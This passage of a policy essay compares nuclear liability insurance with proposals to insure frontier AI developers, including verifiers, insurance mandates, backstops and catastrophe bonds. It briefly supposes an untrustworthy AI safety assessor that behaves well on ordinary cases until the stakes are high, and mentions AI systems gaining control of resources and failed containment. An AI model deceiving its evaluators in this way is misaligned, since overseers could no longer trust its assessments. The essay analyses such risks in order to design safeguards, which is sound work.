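Trout offers two pieces of evidence that the insurers judge risk well. ANI's engineering ratings agree fairly closely with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspectors. This agreement is reassuring, but ANI says it stays in open communication with both bodies, so the three assessments may not be independent.

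He also cites a 1981 study that inferred the chance of a serious accident from insurers' premiums. It arrived at about one for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so a high premium does not prove that they expected many accidents. The 1981 study also appeared two years after a meltdown, which may already have raised premiums. At the least, the insurers did not accept the official estimate.

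Insurers have also been cautious about how much they cover. Despite six decades of mostly profitable experience, the pool offered less cover in real terms in 2019 ($450 million) than in 1957 ($60 million, or about $546 million in 2019 dollars). Its members did keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, raising their share from 31% in 1998 to 66% in 2019. AI policymakers should not assume that private capacity will grow quickly once a market exists.

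### An accident at an insured plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This was roughly half of the $140 million available and about three and a half times the premiums they collected from the whole industry in 1979.

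The scheme compensated people but plainly failed to prevent the accident, although the pools had been insuring reactors for two decades. One possible reason is that an insurer concentrates on the claims it expects. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) describes periodic inspections by the pool's engineers and reports that claims over workers' routine exposure to radiation were becoming a more realistic source of losses. Routine exposure was the paper's subject, so the paper may exaggerate how much attention the engineers gave it. An AI insurer could similarly concentrate on chatbots' bad advice and neglect a rare catastrophe.

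A single accident does not show that the insurers had no effect. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 70 reactors would average one about every six years, and the United States had no uninsured reactors for comparison.

The years since 1979 are more informative. American power reactors have run for over 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas the old rate would have produced more than ten. The insurance pool alone is unlikely to have made reactors so much safer, because it also existed before the 1979 accident.

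Soon after the accident, operators began to inspect one another through a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which visits plants and spreads good practice. The industry also formed a mutual insurer, now Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), whose members must belong to INPO. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recounts a case in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO sent them to the company's board and to the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

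NEIL's members have money at stake in each other's plants. According to AM Best, a credit-rating agency, the mutual can charge each member up to ten times its yearly premium if losses exhaust its funds, although it has never done so. Since the accident, the government has required $1.06 billion of cover for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant, and NEIL is the only insurer that provides it.

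The government also tightened its own rules after 1979, and the accident frightened operators into taking more care. Nobody can separate these influences, because they all began at about the same time. Trout takes much of his nuclear evidence from Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), which concludes that insurance can improve safety in new industries. The nuclear case supports that conclusion if "insurance" includes a mutual insurer, compulsory peer inspection and a strict public regulator. It provides little evidence about an insurer working without them.

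### What carries over to AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. A release of radiation comes from a known place and instruments can measure it, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what would count as an insured "AI incident".

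Trout's 2024 paper proposes a legal category of "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of biological weapons or critical infrastructure. A wrong AI-generated safety assessment would matter to the insurer as a cause of such an event, not as an event in itself, and investigators would have to establish the causal link afterwards.

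A charge of $158 million on each of the 95 nuclear reactors raises $15 billion. Five AI developers would each have to promise $3 billion to raise as much.

### Verifiers that developers choose

The leading alternative to insurance relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify that AI developers meet safety goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has argued for a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that government agencies understand AI less well than developers do, that fixed rules soon become outdated, and that competing verifiers could adapt faster.

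Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of the idea, described how far it had got by late July 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives that month, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.
- California's SB 813 had failed. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general.
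- Connecticut had enacted a pilot lasting several years, in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
- Virginia had told a state commission to study the model.

Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities could take them to whichever credit-rating agency was most generous, and he expects AI developers to do the same. If each of five verifiers independently has a 70% chance of rejecting an unsafe model, a developer that can approach all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one approval.

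Price competition could also encourage verifiers to defer to an AI assessor. If all five used the same one, the developer would not need to shop around for a verifier likely to miss a particular flaw. The state could respond by requiring verifiers to test their assessors on planted defects and withdrawing the licences of verifiers whose assessors do badly. Weil replies that a government able to police verifiers so closely would have little reason to outsource the work.

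Two reforms would weaken that reply somewhat. A government could check how often verifiers miss known defects, which takes less expertise than judging a new model. It could also stop the shopping for verifiers by assigning them at random and paying them from a levy. But neither reform would make verifiers pay for harm they fail to prevent, which is what Weil wants.

A liability shield makes the problem worse. Under a law like SB 813, a developer might rely on a bad AI assessment, obtain a certificate and owe nothing, leaving injured people to bear the loss. The developer would also have no financial reason to fix a danger that the verifier's standard did not cover.

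### Weil's insurers

Weil would replace the verifiers with liability insurers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover for frontier developers and make sure insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge whether a model was safe, so the government would not need to. They might hire the same specialists a verifier would employ. He thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add the insurance requirement.

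His best example is the car insurers' institute that crash-tests new models and rates how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. Insurers fund these tests because they pay when their customers injure pedestrians. AI developers' customers, like car buyers, have little reason to demand protection for strangers.

Developers could still shop around for a lenient insurer. In the earlier example, a developer with an unsafe model would be just as likely to find one among five insurers as to find a lenient verifier among five. But the lenient insurer would pay for the harm, and would learn from it if harm came often enough. Requiring developers to disclose every refusal would help other insurers notice when a developer is shopping around.

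Policies would run for a year and cover everything a developer does. Some changes would require the underwriter to review the policy again, such as a new frontier training run, the public release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Weil's examples do not include a change in who judges safety. Lawmakers or insurers would have to add one, because a developer could otherwise replace its reviewers with an AI assessor partway through the year without a new review of its policy.

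Critics doubt that insurers can price such risks. Weil answers that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and that they covered the first satellites and reactors without a record of losses. Insurers would charge more when a system was hard to evaluate, in effect taxing "opacity and misalignment". A developer would pay a high price to rely on an AI assessor whose miss rate nobody had measured, and could lower that price by letting the insurer test the assessor. This is probably the proposal's most attractive feature for the problem of deferral, although it depends on insurers not underpricing to win customers.

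### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If it covered many firms and many kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and compete for customers before learning about the risk. The largest developers would satisfy the law through captives.

He would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion in cover from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear weapons, or failures that spread through many AI agents. Developers could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. This is stricter than the nuclear law, whose text, published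 by OpenJurist, lists self-insurance among the acceptable forms of primary protection.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with about 0.2% for the nuclear pool. He expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million, which would leave developers unable to comply with a requirement to carry that much insurance. The main obstacle is supply, since the largest developers could afford the $200 million a year that a $2 billion policy would cost even at 10%.

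Trout suggests two ways around this problem. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If the developers didn't cooperate, the government would require insurers to form a joint underwriting association, which would be a pool like ANI and would charge developers higher premiums than the mutual. Either body would probably be the only insurer for these risks and could afford a permanent staff to study them.

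A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does. They would know the technology better than any insurer, and each member would have good reason to check whether a rival's AI assessor worked, since it would share the loss if the assessor failed. But five developers might all want to save money by replacing human reviewers. If they also used similar assessors, the visiting engineers might accept a practice because their own companies did the same. The nuclear mutual at least has an outside regulator checking the same plants.

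In his 2024 paper, Trout also recommends making the developer strictly and exclusively liable for these catastrophes. This would channel claims to one policy, as the nuclear scheme does, but victims could no longer sue a firm that sold the developer a bad assessment. The mutual would then have to make that firm careful, for example by accepting only assessors whose sellers promised to share the cost of the assessors' mistakes.

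### Backstops and catastrophe bonds

Under every proposal, a large enough loss would exhaust the private money available. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. For losses above the insurers' limits, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share, as reactor operators must. If a disaster cost $30 billion and insurance paid $2 billion, five developers would each owe $5.6 billion. Sharing the cost would give developers a strong interest in their rivals' safety, but it would be unfair to a careful developer with no right to inspect the others.

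A government backstop would spread the cost further. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, passed after insurers withdrew from the terrorism insurance market in 2001, requires the government to share the cost of very large attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Trout reports that before the Act passed, the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and private money would pay for the first $20 billion. A free government backstop for the rest is worth $80 million a year. The backstop would help victims, but neither the developer nor its insurer would gain anything by reducing that part of the risk. Trout notes that a well-designed backstop could work like a tax on uninsurable harm. But to set the tax, the government would have to judge how safe each developer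 was, including how far to trust the developer's AI assessors, and these proposals are meant to spare the government from needing that expertise.

A government backstop can be temporary. The Price-Anderson Act originally relied on government indemnity for large accidents, and Congress later added the charges on operators. A timeline from American Nuclear Insurers shows that the private layers became larger than the government's commitment some time after Three Mile Island.

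With catastrophe bonds, investors would cover losses instead of taxpayers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue them through a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors every year. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

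The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want annual payments of 10% to 14%. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. The article estimates that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The money would already be in the account, so payment would not depend on anyone staying solvent. But the amount would be far smaller than the losses from the disasters it is meant to cover.

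A developer's payments would depend on a public index of its safety, which an industry body might compile from the work of evaluators such as METR. On $100 million of cover, a developer that moved from the worst rate to the best would save $4 million a year. If the index overrated a developer that trusted a bad AI assessor, the investors would lose money but the people compiling the index would not, which is the same weakness that credit-rating agencies have.

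The bonds also need a trigger for releasing the money. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but a different kind of disaster might not set it off. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame, but it would make each developer less careful.

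The proposals concern developers' safety in general, so the second column of the table below follows from whom each would trust to judge it.

| Proposal | Who judges reliance on an AI assessor | Who pays if that judgment is wrong | Above private capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification organizations | A licensed verifier, usually chosen by the developer | The developer, or the victims if it has a liability shield | Certification adds no money |
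| Weil's mandate | A liability insurer, perhaps with hired evaluators | The insurer up to its limit, then the developer | Other developers and a public backstop |
| Trout's mandate | A specialist mutual or a pool of insurers | The mutual's members or the pool's insurers | A public backstop |
| Public backstop alone | The private insurer, or the government if it charges by risk | Taxpayers, above the private layer | Nothing guaranteed above its cap |
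| Catastrophe bonds | The compilers of a safety index | Investors, up to the money in the account | Nothing unless combined with another scheme |

### When the loss is too large for the insurer

An insurer with $5 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. Weil concedes that for such extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight for risks that premiums do not reflect.

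He also argues that better containment and closer monitoring prevent both small and large accidents, so an insurer that requires them in its own interest also protects the public from disasters the insurer could never pay for. As an example, he cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that would matter in much worse cases.

The argument is persuasive for containment but weaker for AI assessors. A capable but untrustworthy assessor could keep ordinary claims low until the stakes were high, so an insurer would reward developers for relying on it. Insurers would gain little from testing for that kind of failure, even though everybody else would benefit greatly, so a government would have to require or pay for the tests.

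Compensation is also useless if a disaster leaves nobody to receive it or no courts to award it. Supporters of insurance reply that its purpose is to change behaviour beforehand. But a premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay, and the insurer will pay nothing after such a disaster. Weil proposes that courts impose extra damages after near misses, large enough to charge the developer for the catastrophe it nearly caused.

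Suppose a reckless practice has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm for which nobody could collect damages, for an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a one in 50 chance of causing a near miss that reaches court. To make the developer pay for the larger risk, the court would have to add $50 billion to the damages in the near-miss case. Only the richest developers could pay that, and the court would need a credible estimate of the one in 1,000 chance. Near-miss damages might extend liability to some uninsurable harms, but a direct prohibition would be simpler for practices that could cause an irreversible disaster.

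### Public authority and private gatekeepers

An objection to all of these mandates is that an unelected private body could in effect block a developer from releasing a model, or allow it to rely on an AI assessor when releasing one. The same objection applies to fire codes, but an elected government usually has to adopt those before they bind anyone. An insurer's conditions would bind a developer as soon as it signed the policy.

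Insurers would also have little reason to prevent harm spread thinly over many people, such as the decline of local newsrooms, because, as Trout points out, liability law is poorly suited to such harm. An insurer would lose no money if an AI assessor ignored it. A verification organization has an advantage here because the state would set the goals it certified against.

Secrecy makes the objection stronger. INPO has helped to remove a chief executive, but it usually keeps its safety ratings private, so people who live near a reactor generally cannot read what its most knowledgeable inspectors think of it.

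Defenders of private gatekeepers can reply that AI developers don't answer to voters either, and many developers now decide alone how much to trust an AI assessor. A legislature could also keep the important choices for itself by specifying which risks a policy must cover, requiring insurers to publish their conditions for deferral and their reasons for refusing cover, and giving developers and the public a way to challenge both. Those rules would make a mandate more legitimate, but lawmakers would have to understand the subject better than Weil's simplest version assumes.

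Insurers might also lobby against wider liability to protect themselves and their customers. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. He adds that insurance can also increase liability, because courts tend to award larger damages against insured defendants.

The danger that private supervision will crowd out public regulation has better historical support. Britain's boiler owners set up an inspection association partly to avoid government intervention, and it probably delayed legislation. Legislators who have just passed an insurance mandate may think they have dealt with AI safety, and an agency that never examines AI assessors will not learn how to.

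Trout calls the concern well warranted but argues that private and public regulation can support each other. Industry bodies behave better under a constant threat of government action, and insurers sometimes develop a precaution and then campaign for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags. The nuclear industry fits his argument, since ANI and INPO have worked alongside a public regulator that has its own inspectors and can shut a plant down. The nuclear record is therefore a poor precedent for using insurers instead of a regulator. A mandate modelled on it would give a public agency the insurers' results from testing AI assessors, and the authority to stop a release even if an insurer was willing to cover it.
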